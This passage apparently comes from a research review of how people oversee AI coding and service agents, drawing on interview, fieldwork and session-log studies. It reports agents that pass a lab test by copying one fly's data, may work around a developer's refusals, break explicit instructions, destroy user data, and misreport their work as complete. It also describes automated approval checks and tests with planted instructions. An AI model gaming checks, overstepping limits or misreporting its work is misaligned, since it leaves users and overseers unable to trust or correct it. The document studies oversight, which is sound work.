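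In the same survey, 67% said they checked the agent's reasoning or logs to understand its work, but 42% said they sometimes cut this short or skipped it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee thought that following the reasoning too closely turned a person from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it.

Park and colleagues found that waiting had become a recognisable part of the job. They observed 19 developers working on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised agents. The developers distinguished waiting from monitoring. While an agent ran, one planned the next task, another watched YouTube, and a third read the agent's output on and off. Before the developers drew their diagrams, the researchers showed them Thomas Sheridan's model of supervision, which may have influenced the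 drawings, but that model has no stage for waiting.

Leaving an agent to work does not always free the person's attention. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) described keeping some attention on the agent during short waits, because it might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), researchers asked about running several agents at once, which divides attention further.

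### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are useful for learning why developers do what they do. A session record might show that a developer pasted some code into a prompt, but not that he had given up trying to describe it in words. Interviews also reveal work that leaves no record, such as working out how to phrase a request or getting to know a program well enough to answer questions about it in a meeting.

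Interviews can change how a record should be interpreted. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on working. A log could suggest that it had accepted the refusals and found a permitted way to continue. The developer suspected that it had worked around them, and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits.

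Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all, while 73% of respondents to their survey said they understood it fully. The survey reached a different group and offered fixed answers, but the gap also suggests that people claim less understanding when they have to explain themselves.

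Interviews also can't show whether the checking works. The developer who read every line of his Go code said it looked legit, but an interview can't establish whether he missed a mistake. Another participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said he sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. One of Huang and colleagues' participants had used agents to move a program to a new framework in three days and said of the time since, "I don't think we've caught a single bug", which could mean either that the code was good or that the checks were poor.

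### Which findings depend on short tasks

In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, developers of production software usually gave agents tasks that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Prototypes and a few advanced users' tasks ran for 15 to 25 minutes. The researchers suspect that participants rarely watched their agents work because the results usually came so quickly.

Short tasks may make watching unnecessary, but Park and colleagues' findings suggest that people don't watch more during longer ones and use the time for something else. Some Reddit users said that a good plan let their agents run for days without interruption. One had set up other agents to look out for any that got stuck. This evidence about long tasks is thin, because the observed sessions lasted only 40 minutes and the researchers chose the threads with the most information about supervision, which probably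 favoured enthusiasts. But it is consistent with the older finding that people can't pay attention for long to a display where little happens, so long tasks may be too tedious to watch.

Stopping an agent and starting again works well when the task takes a minute. After several hours, it discards a lot of work, so developers then have more reason to catch mistakes early or find better ways to redirect the agent. Reading every line is also practical only when tasks are short, or at least when changes are small. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents said that changes too large to review well had become more common since AI-assisted coding, while 13% said they had become less common.

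The observation that agents start to drift off task after 30 minutes to an hour was about 2025 models, and newer ones may stay on task longer. But Reddit users in 2026 still complained of agents that drifted over long sessions and built on their own earlier assumptions.

Explaining what one wants is as hard for a short task as for a long one, but a misunderstanding does more damage in a long one. An agent that misreads a one-minute request produces a small piece of wrong code, while an agent working for several days can build a great deal on the same mistake. The developer would also have far more unfamiliar code to review at the end, and would probably rely even more on the plan and the tests.

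## Fieldwork in a laboratory, in tutoring and in everyday use

Developers who don't read an agent's code often rely on tests. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, an agent passed a test with an invalid analysis. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were evaluating agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks such as calculating a summary statistic or plotting a graph. They ran each task under fixed conditions and went through the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

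### Right numbers from a wrong method

In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the team's margin of error, so it passed.

The team discovered the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The agent had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed.

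Suppose five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, an average of 10. If an agent uses only the first fly, it gets 6. If it happens to use only the third, it gets the correct average, but five copies of one fly still make it look as if flies never differ. Scientists need to know how much flies differ to judge whether the light had any effect.

Passi and Singh define a method as an agreed way of doing a task that lets other people trust, reproduce or challenge the result. An agent improvises its steps, which may or may not amount to a method. A correct number from one set of flies doesn't show that they do, since it gives no reason to expect a correct number from the next set.

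The second case is about misaligned data. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (foot in the air). It had to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, and label the leg as swinging whenever the speed rose above a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because flies also move their legs to groom themselves. A separate file recorded when each fly was walking, and the agent had to line up the two files frame by frame.

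The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to check this task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for two curves that rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. But Ryo also described an error that this plot can miss. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program runs without errors and the curves still alternate, but each label is attached to the wrong moment. Passi and Singh recommend visual checks like Ryo's, which are surely useful for large mistakes, but somebody still has to check the frame numbers.

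The team could have told the agent to average each fly separately. They argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt, and Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. A scientist who just wants the analysis done doesn't have that worry, but has to guess which shortcuts the agent might take and spend time ruling them out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt than with the short one, but cost more to run.

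These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how often such errors occurred. The team was also unusually well placed to find them, because it was researching agents' faults and already knew roughly what the answers should be. A scientist using an agent to find something new has no known answer for comparison and can judge the result only by how the agent reached it.

### Reviewing conversations as a weekly duty

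In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at Saarland University in Germany for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Reading the assistant's records was an extra duty on top of the tutors' teaching and grading. The assistant was much less autonomous than the agents in most of the other studies, since it talked to students in a chat window and did not carry out tasks for them. But the tutors' job closely resembles reviewing an agent's work afterwards, and Faas and colleagues expect such jobs to become more common as agents produce more than anyone can watch live.

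Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. They assessed whether the work was stimulating, gave the tutors a sense of mastery, allowed them freedom in how they did it, connected them with other people, and had a tolerable workload. The tutors had few serious complaints about freedom or workload, but they found the job boring, didn't know if they were doing it well, and felt cut off from the students.

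The tutors got bored reading long, similar conversations and repeating the same comments. They also couldn't see their feedback making any difference. For the first two months it made none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

The researchers introduced six changes in week nine:

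| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and other features | One of the two they valued most, though the work was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment for the others | The other favourite; one tutor said it gave "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Liked it, but wanted comments more often |
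| Change to the assistant | Used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, once | Liked seeing an effect, but wanted it to continue |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student | Some could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Said little about it; one used it to bring cases to colleagues |

In the questionnaires, the sense of mastery rose for all but one tutor. All but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, even though they praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how much contact was missing. That may be right, but the ratings are limited evidence because only eight people used the new interface, for about three weeks at the busiest time of their semester.

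The tutors also lacked a standard to judge by. One noticed a problem in one conversation and then the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue convincingly that no interface can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant ought to behave. The biologists could call the single-fly analysis wrong because their laboratory had a rule about averaging. Without such a rule, the tutors couldn't have known whether they were good at the job, even with more frequent feedback.

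Highly trained specialists can also find that overseeing an AI makes their work worse. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a cancer radiation service that had adopted an AI tool for drafting treatment plans. Clinicians review and adjust each plan, so the tool is not an autonomous agent. Planning became 15% faster, but a planner who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. One doctor feared that the staff would become "AI babysitters". A few people found their own remedies. One made a plan without the AI every week, and another ran a weekly bet on what the AI would propose.

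The evidence that these specialists lost skill is mostly self-reported. Passi co-wrote this study, the laboratory report and the Microsoft interviews with developers, so the three are not fully independent.

### Stepping in while the AI is still working

The tutors read conversations after the student had left. Nurses at a blood disease hospital in Tianjin also reviewed patients' exchanges with an AI afterwards. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these nurses for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*. The nurses spent less time repeating themselves to patients, but they had to read the records, correct mistakes and fill gaps. They still considered themselves responsible for what patients learned, and one pointed out that a patient could be left with wrong information if the nurses forgot to check.

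A clinic can avoid that delay by having someone watch live. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 conversations between patients and an AI and never had to stop one. Few forms of oversight are safer, but this one requires a physician for every conversation.

Neither system is much of an agent, and fieldwork on real agents in health care is scarce. People interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) described tightly restricted systems, and one said "we don't like autonomy here". The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for agentic AI, but only two of those reports evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

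Customer service provides much stronger evidence. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, which employs one of the researchers. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while they dealt with all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all chats without the agent.

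Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker if the agent was stuck or the customer seemed upset. Workers could also take over without waiting for a call. The researchers compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
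| Software called the worker because the agent was stuck | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference |
| Software called the worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent was merely stuck. When the customer was already upset, the workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, and more of these customers had to contact the company again. Wang and colleagues think that stepping in earlier would have helped, and that the workers believed these chats could no longer be saved.

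This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when they stepped in. Customers who got upset may have been harder to please from the start, and matching chats on things like the type of enquiry can't fully correct for that. Pay may also have played a part. Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus for the non-standard chats but describe pay for the standard ones only in terms of volume, so workers perhaps had little to gain from rescuing a difficult chat. But workers made more effort when the agent was stuck, under the same pay scheme, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

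Customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the agent finished alone, yet neither the software nor the worker stepped in. These customers were no more likely than others to come back about the same issue, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated. If so, a supervisor who checked only whether the agent had solved the problem would have seen nothing wrong.

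Supervising the agent seems to have helped the workers' other chats, which received slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points), apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Alibaba could instead have some staff only supervise. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice trouble sooner, but the specialists would also spend their days with customers the agent had frustrated, and might lose touch with ordinary enquiries. The tutors' experience suggests that these drawbacks could be serious, since much less oversight was enough to bore them.

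### Personal agents and the limits people set

People who run an agent at home have no employer to set the rules. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that matched searches for OpenClaw's current and earlier names. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and to label what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts.

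Human coders checked the labels on 400 posts and mostly agreed with them. But the researchers had used the same posts to develop the labels, and the coders could see the model's answers, so the labels are probably less accurate across the whole collection.

The most common concerns were autonomy (20% of posts), dependability (20%) and cost (14% on whether the agent was affordable, and another 9% on how much it consumed). Writers got what they wanted in 77% of posts about autonomy and related concerns, but in only 47% of those about dependability and related concerns. When they described a benefit, it was often free time rather than better work. Some kept giving the agent more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

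Others limited access before the agent started. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their own files. Another used only models running on their own machine to handle internal data. A third warned that the default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address take control of the agent, and listed four protections to add. Much of this work requires technical knowledge, and many people who wanted to use OpenClaw struggled just to install it.

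Spending was harder to control. Only 35% of posts about usage and billing described a good experience, the lowest share for any part of the agent. One user discovered that they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, but a message as short as "test" could still use more than 100,000. Ma and colleagues recommend a limit that the agent cannot exceed because, like a sandbox, it works even when the user isn't watching.

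People liked review rules that they could set once. One user had a single rule for anything the agent sent out, "nothing sends without a human", and stepped in only to decide whether to send it. People also didn't mind reading a record afterwards. They resented approval requests in the middle of a task, especially for steps they had already approved. One user's agent ran on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared.

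These preferences show which checks people will tolerate, but not whether those checks work. People are comfortable with a record partly because nobody has to read it. The biologists would have missed the single-fly shortcut if they hadn't read theirs.

Only 29% of posts about the effort of supervising the agent described a good experience. Ma and colleagues conclude that this effort comes with delegation itself, whatever the task. They may be right, but people rarely post on Reddit about supervision that took no effort. The researchers also counted posts rather than people, and the posters were early adopters. The percentages therefore describe this group's posts and can't show how often OpenClaw failed its users.

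### What counts as an error and who notices it

| Setting | What counts as an error | Who can recognise it | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | An invalid method, even if the number is right | Someone who knows the analysis and reads the steps | When someone reviews the trace, or never |
| Tutoring | A reply that teaches badly, for instance by giving too much away | A tutor, though tutors disagreed | At a later review, if a tutor picks that conversation |
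| Customer service | An unsolved problem or an unhappy customer | The customer, then the software or the worker | Often within minutes |
| Personal agent | An unfinished job, an unwanted charge or too much access | The user, if they know where to look | On the bill for charges; perhaps only after misuse for access |

A customer knows almost immediately that a chat is going badly but can't fix the agent's work, and the worker who can fix it may find out too late. Faster warnings would help in that case, but they would help the tutors less, because the tutors first need someone to decide what a good reply is. Students are also unlikely to report a bad explanation, since they use the assistant for things they don't yet understand.

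Laboratory work is closest to programming, because in both an agent's work can pass an automatic test and still be wrong. But a mistake in a program may show up when someone uses it, while other scientists may build on a wrong average in a paper for years before anyone repeats the analysis.

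## Records of real sessions

Claude Code and similar tools log every message a user sends and every command the agent runs, so researchers can count what people do rather than ask them about it. Companies that sell agents have studied their own users' logs, and academics have begun to study logs that open-source developers publish.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February study used whole sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from the company's public API, through which other businesses build products on its models. Staff could not link the API calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they also could not read the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them.

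The findings about experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users still oversee the agent but move from approving each action to monitoring its work. New users check each action at a prompt and can refuse it there, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

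The company itself mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people discovering the settings.

Longer turns could also explain why experienced users interrupt more often per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task, and found that a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. If new and long-standing users differ in the same way, five interruptions in 100 turns would be one per 100 actions for new users, and nine in 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions for experienced users. Experienced users would then interrupt more of their turns but let more actions pass between interruptions, so a higher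 rate per turn doesn't have to mean closer watching. This is only an illustration, because the ratings measure knowledge of a task, not time spent with Claude Code.

Someone who joined in late September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Users this active may have been unusual from the beginning, in which case the figures partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in their behavior over time.

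Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Many of these users, though all paying attention, were not catching a mistake.

It seems well established that heavy users approve fewer actions one by one, but the evidence that they monitor instead is weaker. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but the 91% of turns without an interruption include both turns that a user followed closely and turns that nobody watched. In interviews, developers said they rarely watched agents in real time. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers who watch and interrupt review approval requests less closely. This would fit Anthropic's account, but they leave it for later studies to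 test.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets this fall as a sign that the agent needs less help, but interprets rising interruptions among customers as a sign that they are monitoring the agent. Both interpretations may be right, but they mean that either a rise or a fall in interventions can be seen as good news.

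### Long turns and human involvement

The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

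A long turn isn't necessarily a long stretch of independent work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, analysed Claude Code records from clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

The same analysis classed 83% of the very longest turns as having low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30% of the time. This label can overstate the lack of oversight, because a user would have to be active for more than 27 minutes of a 90-minute turn to avoid it, and someone who sat and read the agent's output would probably not count as active. The records also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

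On the public API, Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because, when staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a message that a customer's software passes to the agent for moderation contains a person's words, but that person isn't directing the agent. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

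People can be involved in a session in different ways, from choosing the goal to checking each command. Anthropic's study of expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

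In the same study, sessions went better when the user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of apparent novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else. This may suggest that knowledge helps people correct an agent, but the measure is partly circular because the model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude.

### Prompts approved and plans rejected

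In the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier description of auto mode. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Many users may well click without reading, as the company thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests, but the rate doesn't establish this. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 98% of them. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as was the case in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

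The figure for plans shows that people don't accept everything an agent proposes, though they may be no better at spotting danger in a plan. A plan describes what the agent is going to build, which the user usually has an opinion about, and it is easy to reject because no work depends on it yet. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, or because reading it gave them a better idea.

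Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. About 62% had bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

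Because of these choices, the 97% covers only the prompts that remained after users had switched off the ones that annoyed them. A user who has approved every Python command in advance may look quite careful in the approval statistics.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The same announcement compares harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

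Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and 24 in each caused serious harm, the two modes would be equally dangerous. But if the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out that the two modes are equally dangerous.

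The company also did not assign people to a mode. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and Anthropic had told users that it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse. Some of the manual sessions probably also belonged to users with the broad rules described above, so many commands in those sessions would have run without a prompt.

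The result still shows that serious unrequested harm happens in sessions where a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions. The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode causes less of this harm, and it comes from the company that was trying to justify the change.

### Cursor's automated check

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has its own version of the automated approval check. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak, who work at Cursor, give figures on the check and explain that it can open files before deciding, because whether a script is safe to run may depend on its contents. Allowlists and a sandbox already cover many commands, so only a small share of the agent's actions reach the check.

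It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can then look for a safer way to continue, as in Claude Code and Codex, and the user is interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

OpenAI's check refused only 0.9% of the actions that reached it during use inside the company. The refusal rate depends on which actions reach the check, and a product that sends only doubtful cases to its reviewer should see more refusals. OpenAI's lower rate therefore doesn't show that Cursor's check is stricter.

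Gomes and McPeak built their first tests from about 12 hours of the company's own sessions, which yielded 6,122 labelled examples without duplicates. The worst actions rarely appeared in these sessions, so they also invented cases, such as an agent reading passwords or obeying instructions planted in a file. They ran cases repeatedly. If the check allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the check's instructions were unclear. They report how rarely the check disturbs people, but not what share of the dangerous cases it caught.

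### Sessions that developers publish

Since companies decide what to report about their own products, public logs are a useful check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who record them with a tool called Entire and publish the logs. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with about 229,000 user prompts. Claude Code accounts for roughly 69% of the sessions. The developers are early adopters who are willing to make their prompts public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

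Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%, so they objected in about half. For Claude Code alone, the combined figure is roughly 44%. An AI model classified turns as pushback or not, and its answers matched the researchers' 79% of the time on a test set of 100 prompts. If the same error rate held throughout, the real rate of pushback could be anywhere from about 25%, if every mistake were a false alarm, to about 67%, if every mistake were a miss. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, though the true rate is probably nearer the published figure because errors in both directions partly cancel out.

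The pushback category also includes users who changed their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), which may not reflect any failure by the agent.

Baumann and colleagues also tracked what happened to the code. Each time a developer commits a change, meaning that they save it to the project's history, Entire records which lines the agent wrote. Users committed 59.4% of all the code that agents produced, and deleted about 30% before committing. In the April version of the data, only 44.3% had survived. The researchers divide sessions by who wrote the committed lines:

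| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code kept | New security warnings per 1,000 lines | Security warnings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 25.0% | n/a | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Both | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| The agent (99% or more) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Baumann and colleagues call the last group vibe coding, and its share rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Elsewhere the term means not carefully reviewing the code, but here it refers only to who wrote it. Many of these users were demanding. An AI model that the researchers used to sort people by behaviour classed the user as an "expert nitpicker" in 36.7% of vibe coding sessions. Users kept more of the agent's code in this group, which could mean the code was better or they checked it less. The researchers acknowledge that they can't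 tell which.

The warnings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws. By this count, vibe coding introduced about nine times as many warnings as people did alone. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 3.8 times, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though both figures are higher for vibe coding. A third of the warnings concern a single practice, in which an automated build step refers to outside code by a label that can later point to something else. The table also shows that vibe coding fixed more warnings, presumably because agents worked more on the parts of programs where such warnings arise. It is hard to say how much of the difference the agents caused without knowing what people would have written for the same tasks.

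These logs support Anthropic's finding that people take plans seriously. The command Claude Code uses to finish planning and ask to begin makes up about 0.1% of agents' actions in the data, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Anthropic would probably count some of these interruptions as rejected plans.

### What goes wrong and who corrects it

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what users objected to in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers had exported 14,789 of these sessions with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from the first version of SWE-chat, so the findings are not independent of Baumann and colleagues'.

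An AI model read each session and listed breakdowns, which had to be visible in something the developer said. A second pass threw out almost half of them for lack of evidence, often because the first pass had accused the agent of skipping work that it might have done out of sight. This left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. A breakdown can belong to more than one type:

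| Type of breakdown | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared ten of ten tasks complete, after which the feature failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test with the wrong expected answer |
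| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
| Botched a command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the user's system didn't accept |

Faulty code accounts for a surprisingly small share. This may be partly because it is easier to check whether an agent followed instructions than whether its code is correct. A developer who told the agent not to touch a file notices at once when it does, but may not discover a subtle bug until long after the session ends.

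In 90.5% of breakdowns, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and Tang and colleagues found just 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing users' data, and the agent then tried to make a similar change again. The count of 11 is imprecise because the AI model made more errors on severity than on any other label, agreeing with the experts on only 64% of test cases. When the researchers repeated the process on 500 sessions with a different model, the share of such damage stayed below 2%, a much higher limit than 11 in 16,118.

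The paper's best-known figure is that developers had to push back in 91.5% of the breakdowns that were visibly resolved. The agent corrected itself in another 3%, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.5%. These percentages cover only 1,504 of the 16,118 breakdowns (9.3%). For the rest, the log doesn't show how the matter ended, often because people report failures more readily than they confirm that something now works.

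The method almost guarantees a high figure. The study counts a breakdown only if a developer objected to something, so it usually misses mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before anyone complains. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers dealing with breakdowns as they arise. That is plausible for the problems people notice, but the study can't show what share of all mistakes agents correct by themselves.

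In command-line sessions, where people tend to delegate broader tasks, agents broke an instruction in half of the breakdowns, compared with a third in code editors. Damage by command-line agents also more often extended beyond the code to the whole project or to outside systems. Breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of those that remained. Misreported work is a particular problem for an overseer who relies on the agent's summary.

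Tang and colleagues count about five breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions come from SWE-chat, whose first version reported pushback in 41% of turns. The SWE-chat figure is so much higher because Baumann and colleagues label every prompt separately, while Tang and colleagues count several complaints about one problem as a single breakdown and discard doubtful cases. A failure rate from session records is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with a definition of the events it counts.

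### Does the agent ask more often than people interrupt?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company considers these stops an important kind of oversight. Baumann and colleagues report the reverse, and conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

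| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Population | Interactive users of Claude Code in general | Open-source developers who publish their Claude Code sessions |
| What counts as asking | Claude judges that the agent sought clarification | Apparently, the agent used a tool for multiple-choice questions |
| How often the agent asks | More often than users interrupt | 1.4% of turns |
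| How often users interrupt | 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience | 3.3% to 6.0%, depending on who writes the code |

The two studies roughly agree about interruptions but disagree about the agent's questions, probably mostly because they define questions differently. An agent can ask something by calling a special tool that shows the user a set of options, or by ending its reply with a question. Baumann and colleagues seem to count only the tool calls. Anthropic's category looks much broader, since its list of reasons for stopping includes offering a choice of approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting passwords or access (12%).

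The studies' dates are a less likely explanation, because the rate of questions in the public logs stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 even though Claude Code changed a good deal that year. Differences between the users may matter more. Someone working on their own open-source project, with nobody to answer to, might write standing instructions that tell the agent to proceed without asking, but neither study tests this.

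The 1.4% figure is also unreliable. According to an appendix to the same paper, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested. The logs contain 8,601 uses of the question tool, or nearly four for every 100 prompts. If the higher figures are right, agents asked about as often as people interrupted, even on the narrow definition. Since the sessions are public, someone could settle this by counting the questions that agents typed as ordinary text.

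Even then, the frequency of questions would not show whether they were useful. Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. One question at the right time would have prevented the "cancel my job" incident.

### What session records leave out

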